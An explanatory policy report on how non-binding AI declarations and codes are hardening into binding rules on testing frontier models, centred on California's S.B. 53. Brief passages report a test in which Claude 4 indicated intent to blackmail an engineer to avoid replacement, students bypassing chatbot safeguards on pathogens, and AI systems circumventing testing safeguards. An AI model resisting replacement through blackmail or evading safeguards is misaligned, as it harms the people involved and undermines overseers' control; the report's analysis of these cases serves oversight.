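# How non-binding international AI declarations become binding rules on testing frontier models

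## What separates a declaration from a binding obligation?

Since 2019 governments and AI companies have signed several non-binding international texts on how developers should build and test advanced AI. They include principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies; a code of conduct from the G7; declarations from a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023; and promises companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The European Union and three US states have since passed laws on some of the same subjects. The laws, like most of the later declarations, concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Hardening means that the content of a non-binding text becomes legally obligatory, becomes more precise, or gains an authority to enforce it.

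In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to set "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would become intolerable, and to assess whether their models had crossed them (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies). Sixteen months later, California put a similar phrase into a statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (S.B. 53). It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a document describing their approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Companies choose their own thresholds in both cases, but ignoring the Seoul promise risked embarrassment, while ignoring the California requirement risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

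### What testing a frontier model involves

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gives examples in its analysis of S.B. 53. In a classroom exercise at MIT that tested both capability and safeguards, students tried to find out whether chatbots could help people without special training make a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, they had bypassed the safeguards and identified four candidate pathogens. In a test of behaviour, researchers told Anthropic's Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Its responses indicated an intent to blackmail the engineer.

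Test results can guide a decision only once someone compares them with a threshold. If the model comes too close to it, the developer adds safeguards, tests again and decides whether to release. Most of the policy debate concerns pre-deployment testing, which happens before release. But the Seoul signatories also promised to assess risks during training "as appropriate", and S.B. 53 covers models that a company uses only internally.

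The developer can run these tests itself, and it has the earliest and deepest access to the model but also a commercial interest in the outcome. A government institute can run them too. At the 2023 summit, the UK government launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, and its first goal was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation. In the United States, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists pre-deployment evaluation agreements between the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The third option is independent evaluators, outside experts who probe a model's performance and weaknesses. In a separate UK government statement on safety testing, governments at the 2023 summit acknowledged an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", which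 leaves open who carries them out.

An audit is easy to confuse with a test of the model, but they are different. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes a review in which an outside party assesses whether a company complies with an internal policy, a standard or a law. The reviewer need not test the model. A company that ran poor tests could still pass a review against its own policy if that policy required nothing better.

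### Obligation, precision, delegation

The usual way to measure how hard a text is comes from political science. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues place agreements on three dimensions:

- Obligation: the rule legally binds states or other actors, so that others can judge their conduct by the rules, procedures and arguments of law.
- Precision: the rule defines without ambiguity the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids.
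- Delegation: third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

Hard law is binding, is precise or can become precise, and has some authority to interpret and enforce it. For example, the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a vague phrase that courts have made increasingly exact through precedent. Soft law covers texts that fall short on one or more of these dimensions because they are not binding, or are too imprecise or too unsupervised to work as law.

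*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, a companion article by two of the five authors, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, uses a shorthand for obligation, precision and delegation, in that order. A capital letter stands for a high level, a small letter for a moderate one and a dash for a low one, so fully hard law is [O,P,D]. A dash can include a small amount. For example, a consultative body that helps governments bargain gets a dash for delegation, while a body that monitors conduct or offers non-binding arbitration gets a small d. The descriptions in Abbott and colleagues are easy to put into this shorthand. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is [O,P,D]. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing, so it is [O,P,–]. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on European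 security, was explicitly non-binding and moderately precise, so it is [–,p,–].

The letters measure legal form, not strictness. A declaration can have the same substance as a statute. A more precise rule isn't necessarily stricter either. Abbott and colleagues point out that "drive slowly" may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if drivers would have done 50 anyway. If a legislature turns an undemanding promise on AI testing into law without changing its substance, the law will be undemanding too.

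*Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes legal positivists as rejecting a sliding scale and holding that a text either binds or doesn't. On that view, the summit declarations are not law and there is little point in grading them. This binary answers the question a court would ask, but it is less helpful for comparing statutes, since it would put S.B. 53 in the same category as a law that prescribed every test and required inspectors to observe them.

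### Three texts, coded

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through "systems for safety testing, through evaluations". Obligation is low because the declaration uses the verbs "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and places responsibility for testing on companies, which were not parties to it. Precision is low because the passage doesn't specify which tests to run, on which models, or what should follow from a bad result, so nobody could determine whether a given developer had complied. Delegation is also low, since the declaration only supports a research network and plans another meeting in 2024, so the overall code is [–,–,–].

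The Seoul commitments are harder to classify. Their preamble calls them voluntary, so they create no legal obligation, although some of the language sounds like a contract: the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. They are more precise than Bletchley, with eight numbered undertakings, a deadline for publishing a safety framework (the document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for and how it will act on the results), and a requirement that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But each company defines its own thresholds, and the phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, once to qualify the use of outside evaluations, so a small p for precision seems right. The signatories gave no one the authority to judge them and promised only to explain how,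 "if at all", outsiders take part in checking their adherence. The code is therefore [–,p,–], the same as the Helsinki Final Act.

S.B. 53 clearly earns a capital O for obligation, because a large developer faces a penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework, omits a required document or doesn't report a serious incident. It earns only a lowercase p for precision, because it is exact about coverage and some deadlines but loose about testing. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and it gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic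 risks.

The rating for delegation is open to dispute. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, and a court decides, which is real third-party authority, but no agency is responsible for checking the tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. [O,p,d] is a fair reading, though someone who gives the courts more weight would write [O,p,D]. The disagreement arises partly because a single letter covers both settling disputes and making and implementing rules, for which Abbott and colleagues list separate indicators.

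Between Seoul and S.B. 53, obligation and delegation rose while precision about testing hardly changed. In other cases, precision rises after an obligation is already in place. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general in its language, roughly [O,–,–]. Two years later, governments added the Montreal Protocol, which was detailed but still delegated little, making it [O,P,–].

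### How content hardens

A non-binding text can acquire legal force by several routes.

1. A statute borrows a definition. The legislature copies wording from a non-binding text, and courts then apply it like any other words in the statute.
2. A statute refers to an outside text. The law points to a standard instead of restating it, so the standard acquires legal weight and whoever revises it may change the duty. S.B. 53 contains a mild version: a large developer must describe how it approaches incorporating international standards into its framework, but the act does not name one that it has to adopt.
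3. A code serves as proof of compliance. The law sets a broad duty, and a company that follows a voluntary code can point to the code to show that it has met the duty. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works in this way.
4. A law binds a company to its own published promise. The legislature makes the company publish a policy and penalises departures from it, so the company writes the content and the state supplies the force. This is the main mechanism of S.B. 53.
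5. A treaty replaces a voluntary procedure. Governments that have worked under a non-binding arrangement negotiate a binding agreement on the same subject and turn its expectations into duties. Something similar happened with human rights, where the aspirational Universal Declaration preceded a covenant on civil and political rights that bound its parties, spelled out the concepts and set up modest institutions.

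These routes can combine, as in California's S.B. 53, which lets a state office designate a federal guidance document as an alternative standard for incident reports. A developer that opts in counts as compliant with California's reporting rules if it meets that standard and violates California law if it doesn't. Guidance that may not have been binding when it was written would then bind any developer that opted in.

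The routes differ most in who controls the content. A legislature that borrows a definition can edit it first. If it refers to an outside standard, it gives some control to a standards body, and if it enforces a company's own promises, it gives most of the control to the company. A slower route involves no drafting. Abbott and colleagues note that non-binding declarations can shape practice and expectations over time until customary law emerges.

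### Grading the evidence of influence

A law's resemblance to an earlier declaration does not show that the declaration led to it. The available evidence for such a link has three levels of strength, and S.B. 53 provides an example of each.

The best evidence that a declaration shaped a law is a citation, either in the law itself or from the people who drafted it. In the press release *What They Are Saying*, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, wrote that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments on safety testing and that S.B. 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". But the release does not name Seoul, and it may be referring to testing promises the same four companies made at the White House in July 2023. The act's findings describe companies' voluntary frameworks as an industry best practice, also without naming a summit. They do cite *The California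 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists that report, the EU AI Act and an earlier Californian bill, S.B. 1047, as the bill's inspirations, but not Seoul. The citations therefore support the claim that voluntary commitments influenced the law, but they don't show how much the international text contributed.

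Recurring wording is weaker evidence but still useful, particularly when the phrase is unusual. It shows that two texts are related, but not which one drew on the other. Both the Seoul commitments and S.B. 53 call for the protection of "unreleased model weights", the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Few people would arrive at that phrase independently, but California's drafters could have taken it from the earlier White House commitments of 2023 or from a company's policy.

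The weakest evidence that a declaration influenced a law is that the law came later. Both may have drawn on the same source. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, the Seoul commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. A legislator who had never heard of Seoul could have read those frameworks and written much the same bill. California's chronology supports this possibility, since Senator Wiener introduced S.B. 1047, which would have required safety protocols, in February 2024, three months before the summit. Newsom later vetoed the bill. There have also been so many declarations since 2019 that any AI law passed now comes after several of them, whether or not its drafters read them. Timing is better at ruling influence out, since a bill's first draft cannot have drawn on a summit that had not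 yet happened.

### The main texts by date

- May 2019: OECD AI Principles.
- October 2023: G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: Bletchley Declaration.
- 21 May 2024: the leaders' text in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to which the UK government added further signatories on 7 February 2025.
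- 22 May 2024: Seoul Ministerial Statement, which 27 nations signed, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.
- June 2024: EU AI Act (binding).
- February 2025: statement of the AI Action Summit, Paris.
- July 2025: EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
- 29 September 2025: California's S.B. 53 (binding), on the date given in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025).
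- December 2025: New York's RAISE Act (binding).
- 2026: declaration of the AI Impact Summit, India; Illinois S.B. 315 (binding).

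## What have the summit declarations said about testing frontier models?

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments issued declarations at AI summits in Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Two more texts followed in the autumn of 2026, outside the summit series. None of these texts is binding. They differ a good deal on who should do the testing and how many exceptions are allowed, and most leave out something an earlier group of signatories had promised.

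### Bletchley, November 2023

The Bletchley Declaration makes developers responsible for testing. Its commitments for governments are looser. In the text on the UK government's website, the signatories said their national policies would include "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing", but added that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A government satisfied with its existing laws could sign without changing anything. The United States and China both signed, and did not both sign another summit declaration until New Delhi. As follow-up, the signatories promised to support a research network and to meet again in 2024.

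A smaller group went further on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the British chair's summary of a session between ten AI companies and the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, without China. The participants acknowledged that external tests for harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", and the governments accepted a growing role in seeing that such tests happen. The summary also has escape clauses, since the governments' role depends on "locally applicable legal frameworks" and they would take account of international standards "where possible". Still, no later summit text made the case for testing before release so directly, although nobody signed the summary and any participant could later attribute the wording to the chair.

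### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later, the same ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration. The main text doesn't mention testing. The leaders "note" the safety commitments that companies had made at the same summit, which in diplomatic drafting means recording that the commitments exist without endorsing them. Testing comes up in an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, where the leaders acknowledged the Bletchley chair's summary and listed things their countries might do together, including "the exchange or joint creation of evaluations".

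The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. According to the UK government, a Chinese delegation did join the day's discussions. In the Australian government's copy of the statement, the ministers recognise their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models developed in their countries that could pose severe risks. At Bletchley, the smaller group had talked about seeing that evaluations "are undertaken". Promoting evaluations is an easier standard to meet, because a government can promote them without any taking place. The ministers also planned for their institutes to collaborate on "safety testing guidelines", but set no date.

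### The promised risk thresholds

The Seoul ministers set a date for one promise about evaluation, the only such date in any of these declarations. The promise concerned thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks become severe without added safeguards. The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify shared thresholds and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France.

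The statement describes two kinds of dangerous capability to look for: the ability to give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission.

The British co-hosts announced a firmer commitment than the ministers had signed. The UK government's press release says countries agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and quotes the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, as saying "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The signed text contains only a plan and an ambition, and names no country, institute or working group to write the proposals, so when the deadline came, nobody in particular was responsible for meeting it.

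The deadline was the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, published a 30 January draft of the summit statement in its article *Leaked*. The draft contains no thresholds and no plan to develop them. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes "the voluntary commitments launched there", and turns to information integrity and transparency. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft lacked "anything concrete around either technical AI research or government testing of AI systems". Transformer attributed the omission to the summit's leadership, since its chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

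The final statement kept the draft's title and at least some of its sentences, including one about the diversity of the AI ecosystem that Business Standard (2025) quotes. By that newspaper's count, 58 countries signed, along with the European Union and the African Union. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. The Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* describes the text as building on the work of Bletchley and Seoul. The text praises both summits, but the drafters had dropped the work on thresholds that ministers were supposed to bring to Paris.

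The absent governments returned a year later in New Delhi, where the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the declaration. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "frontier" or "testing", and it does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. The closest the signatories came to testing was to recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that countries may choose to use.

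In September 2026, a group of national leaders raised thresholds again in a joint call for UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This wording presupposes thresholds, but the leaders didn't propose any. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 again doesn't mention thresholds, though it does cover risks that the Seoul ministers picked out. Its signatories want common evaluation methods to focus on misuse, including chemical and biological misuse, and on loss of control. Officials may well have worked on thresholds in other forums, but two and a half years after Seoul, no declaration has presented the proposals or explained what happened to them.

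### Autumn 2026: two texts, seven weeks apart

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated 21 September, is blunter than anything from the summits. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. The Finnish copy carries signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the signatories were largely making demands of companies that other governments regulate.

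On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a second text. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

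| | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Governments and the European Commission | Governments and companies |
| Testing before release | "mandatory pre-deployment testing" | Not mentioned separately; safety standards apply "across the model lifecycle" |
| Outside evaluators | Qualified, with "sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers support them "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; nothing on access |
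| National authorities | Governments coordinate common standards | "strict compliance" with standards that authorities set or recognise, under their oversight |
| Thresholds | A new institution might convene states when models cross them | None |
| New international arrangements | Explore creating an institution that sets standards and enables verification | Establish a common evaluation framework; explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help |
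| Test results | Nothing specific | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format |

In September, the leaders called for companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing. No leader promised a law, and a company can make a test mandatory for its own staff in a policy that it is free to rewrite. Stanciuc, and surely most readers, read the call as a demand for mandatory testing before release, which is stronger than what the leaders asked for. The September text does specify that testing should happen before deployment and that outside evaluators should have access. Without that access, outside evaluation is worth little, because an evaluator who can only use the public version of a model may never see what it does with its safeguards switched off.

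The November paragraph on evaluators qualifies its commitment twice in one sentence. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The reference to existing practices weakens the commitment most, because a developer that already works with outside evaluators can continue unchanged, and one that has never given them access can cite that as its existing practice.

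A few lines earlier, though, all the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that the competent national authorities have set or "recognized", under those authorities' oversight and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". They don't qualify this promise with "appropriate" or "proportionate". September's leaders had not mentioned national oversight, so the November text is stronger on this point.

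The promise's effect depends on what the authorities do, because the declaration does not supply the rules that signatories promise to obey. The promise repeats a duty that companies already had in countries with a demanding testing standard, and requires nothing in countries without a standard. The word "recognized" would also cover a standard that an authority adopts but somebody else wrote, perhaps an industry body. A government could give the promise content later without reopening the text.

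Some parts of the declaration are firmer. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The Seoul ministers had written of frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" models, a phrase that excludes models a company keeps to itself. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels. But the declaration sets no deadline for the promised common evaluation framework and doesn't say who will write it, whereas the promise on thresholds did have a deadline. According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth.

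### Did the companies soften the text?

The hedges are probably there because companies signed in November and not in September. Leaders can easily demand mandatory testing from firms that don't have to sign, but a firm that does will read the wording carefully. The hedges also cluster in the paragraph on developers, which fits this explanation. The phrase about existing arrangements would also protect the voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have with the US government.

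But the group of governments also changed. Only five of the September countries are on the Dutch list for November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. France, Japan and the United Kingdom had not joined the September call, and any of them might have refused the word "mandatory" regardless of who else signed. France, as host, may also have wanted a text that the United States or Google could accept, though neither did.

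The earlier texts don't show a simple link between company involvement and the strength of the wording either. Ministers signed the Seoul statement without any companies, yet it has many hedges. Ten companies took part in the Bletchley session that called for tests before and after deployment, although it made governments responsible for seeing that external tests were done. The "strict compliance" sentence applies equally to the governments and to the companies that signed in November.

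Dated drafts would help show whether the companies added "where appropriate". They did not if the phrase was already in a draft that circulated only among governments, and they probably did if it first appeared after companies had sent comments. The public copies show only small, late changes. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list. It calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification". So someone was still editing the text around the time of publication, but this edit made it slightly stronger and did not concern the developers' paragraph.

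If the same nine governments sign a later text without the companies and keep the hedges, that would be rough evidence that the companies mattered less than their signatures suggest. For now, the companies probably influenced the clause on existing practices, which mainly benefits developers, though a government with a voluntary testing programme might want it too. Their influence on the rest is a reasonable guess.

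### What the November citations add

The November signatories credit several earlier efforts with having "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". They name the Hiroshima process, which produced the G7 code of conduct; the company commitments from Seoul; the G7's AI meeting at Évian in June 2026; a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September; and the September call. This is strong evidence of a link between those efforts and the November text, because the people who adopted the text say what they were building on.

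The list omits the Bletchley Declaration, the 2025 Paris statement, the New Delhi declaration, and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The signatories therefore cite what companies promised at Seoul but not what governments promised there, which included the thresholds.

Citing the older promises as groundwork describes the past and does not renew them. A company that ignored its Seoul commitments would not break any part of the Paris Declaration. The wording is slightly more supportive than the "note" of 2024, and it keeps the commitments in circulation when a large group of governments could easily leave them out, as one had in New Delhi.

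The declaration's citation of earlier texts could matter more later. The signatories want their common evaluation framework to build "on existing frameworks", and they promise to comply with standards that national authorities recognise. An official who needs such a standard quickly and would rather not write one could pick the G7 code or a standard based on the Seoul commitments, and cite the declaration as proof that governments and companies already accept the chosen text as a starting point. The official's decision, rather than the citation, would give the older text some real authority.

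### The network of government institutes

The main body the summits produced is a network of government institutes that test and study advanced AI. Britain launched the first institute at Bletchley. By the Seoul summit, the United States, Japan and Singapore had set up their own, according to the UK government. In the Statement of Intent, the leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reported this as an agreement to form a network, which overstated the wording, though the network was later formed.

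Unlike the thresholds, the network was backed by organisations with staff and budgets, and it didn't require agreement on how much risk is too much. Institutes can compare methods while their governments disagree about regulation. The network has also continued under a new name, which no longer includes the word "safety". In the November 2026 text it is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

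The network's job is to improve testing methods. The Seoul leaders listed possible work such as sharing information about models, building evaluations together and promoting international standards. November's signatories see a role for it in making methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". Comparability matters because two teams can test the same model with different prompts and tools and reach different conclusions about whether it is dangerous. A legislature that wants to require testing also needs an accepted method. But none of the declarations lets the network demand a model from a developer, order a test or block a release, so delegation, in the terms of legalization theory, is still close to zero.

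In July 2026, participants in a policy dialogue on AI cooperation broadly agreed that the world needs independent evaluators in addition to government testing institutes, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

### The United Nations in 2026

All the summit texts came from selected groups of countries. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought together all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of its four themes. The dialogue received the first report of a 40-member scientific panel, whose co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

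The consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, help explain why the UN's work has not centred on testing. Tanner and colleagues report that most groups ranked safety first, but governments alone put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack skills and infrastructure. The New Delhi declaration, which has many signatories and does not mention testing, is consistent with the governments' ranking. The dialogue's current mandate ends with its next session, in New York in May 2027.

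The Security Council met on AI on 23 September 2026, a day after the Dutch government published the leaders' call. Unlike an AI summit, the Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member. The November signatories cite the meeting but mention no resolution.

China, which signed neither of the autumn texts, is building an alternative. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The six big countries absent from the September call, including the United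 States, China and India, all belong to the G20.

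## What became of the OECD principles and the G7 code of conduct?

Governments still use two documents that preceded the summit declarations. In May 2019, ministers from the OECD's member countries adopted principles for all kinds of AI. In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, G7 leaders issued a code of conduct for organisations that build the most advanced systems. Legislators have copied the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word, but doing so did not create a duty to test. The G7 code covers testing in detail, but so far it has mainly led to voluntary company reports.

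### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) came out of four meetings of an expert group with more than 50 members from government, business, trade unions and universities. It contains five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI systems, on shared benefits, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations for governments, such as investing in research. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but it carries an expectation that governments "will do their best" to implement it. OECD members chose this form for AI, although the OECD can also adopt Decisions, which legally bind every member that does not abstain.

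In June 2019, leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. That gave the text an audience well beyond the OECD's mostly wealthy members. But *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) notes that the G20 version places no direct legal obligation on states or organisations.

The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an AI system, partly to cover systems that generate text and images. In May 2024 it revised the principles, adding language on misinformation and misuse. It also added that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. In a report on how countries had implemented the principles, the OECD (2024) justified this addition by citing discussions at the Bletchley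 summit about humans losing control of AI. The summit therefore helped to change the OECD's text within six months, though neither was binding. Bletchley's signatories had also called for safety testing, but the OECD did not add a principle on that.

The same report claims that the principles have had a large influence. By early 2024, 41 of the 46 countries that had adopted the Recommendation had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. These numbers are weak evidence of influence, because the OECD collects initiatives from national officials and sorts them by the principle they relate to. A government's purchase of a supercomputer counts towards the principle on digital infrastructure even if nobody involved had read that principle. The report's specific examples are better evidence. Italy,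 Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies draw on the principles, and the US standards agency NIST used an OECD classification scheme in its guidance on managing AI risks.

Nobody checks whether any particular government or company follows the principles. An OECD committee must report on their implementation to the organisation's council within five years of the latest revision, and at least every ten years after that.

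### The words that reached binding law

The OECD's definition has had a clearer effect. The table compares it part by part with the definitions in the EU AI Act and in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which is a treaty (Council of the European Union, 2024).

| Part of the definition | OECD, 2023 | Framework Convention, 2024 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | "machine-based system" | Same | Same |
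| Purpose | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Same | Same |
| What it does | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same | Same |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Same | Same |
| Effect on physical or virtual environments | "can influence" | "may influence" | "can influence" |
| Autonomy | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | Same | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
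| Change after release | Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | Same | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The treaty changes one verb in the OECD's revised definition of an AI system. The EU's AI Act rearranges the end of the definition and uses the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" from the OECD's original 2019 version. California's S.B. 53 uses much of the same language to define an AI model, including "explicit or implicit objectives".

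This match is too close to be a coincidence, and other evidence supports the link. The OECD reported in April 2024 that both the AI Act and the Convention had adopted its updated definition. The OECD has an interest in making that claim, but the AI Act's preamble also says the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. The definition is therefore the best-documented case in this period of non-binding wording becoming binding.

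The borrowing went in both directions. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it took the phrase "human-defined objectives" from the OECD's 2019 text but added "content" to the list of outputs, which the OECD did not do until its 2023 revision. By then, officials were writing the two definitions in parallel, so it would be misleading to call either one the source of the other.

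Definitions are easy to share. Every legislature that regulates AI needs to define it, and companies that operate in several countries benefit if the definitions match. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of intentional overlap between rules as a way to ease trade and to stop firms from choosing the most convenient regulator. A shared definition also commits governments to very little, because it settles which systems a law covers but lets each legislature decide what the developers of those systems must do.

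### Why no duty to test came with it

The OECD Recommendation contains no duty to test AI systems, so lawmakers could not have copied one from it. It mentions testing only twice. It lists "test, evaluate, verify and validate" as one phase in an AI system's life, between building the system and releasing it. To help products move from research to the market, it also advises governments to consider controlled environments, which regulators call sandboxes, where companies can try out AI systems.

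The other principles arguably imply a duty to test, but a company could satisfy their wording with almost any test. Developers should apply "a systematic risk management approach" to each phase of a system's life, including testing, and it is hard to see how they could know that a system is "robust, secure and safe" without testing it. The text does not mention dangerous capabilities, outside evaluators or what to do after a bad result.

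The AI Act's structure also limits how much the definition of an AI system it borrowed from the OECD matters for frontier testing. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that the Act distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models and has separate rules for models that pose systemic risks. Those rules contain the duty to evaluate frontier models, and the OECD has no equivalent category for such models.

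Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the AI Act's broader requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that the EU's own expert group issued in 2019. The OECD, by contrast, says countries have begun to codify the OECD principles in binding laws. Both accounts could be partly right. The guidelines and the principles appeared within weeks of each other and cover similar ground, so it is hard to credit either one with a general idea like accountability. The Act's definition of an AI system is easier to trace because its wording is so specific.

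### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. On 17 May 2024 it adopted its Framework Convention on AI, which countries outside Europe can also join. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Marcu, 2024) describes the convention as the first treaty to set binding rules on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

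The OECD recommends that "AI actors" respect human rights, be transparent and manage risks. The Convention turns similar principles into obligations for governments. Each government that joins must adopt or maintain measures that give effect to the principles, and must report on what it has done to a conference of the parties. The treaty places no direct duties on companies and would affect them only through national law.

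Unlike the OECD text, the Convention contains a duty on testing. Article 16 requires governments to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must require testing of AI systems before their first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". The treaty does not specify who runs the tests, what they should look for or when a result should block a release. It also mostly exempts research on systems that developers have not yet made available for use, so it would be poorly suited to regulating a frontier model that a company keeps for itself.

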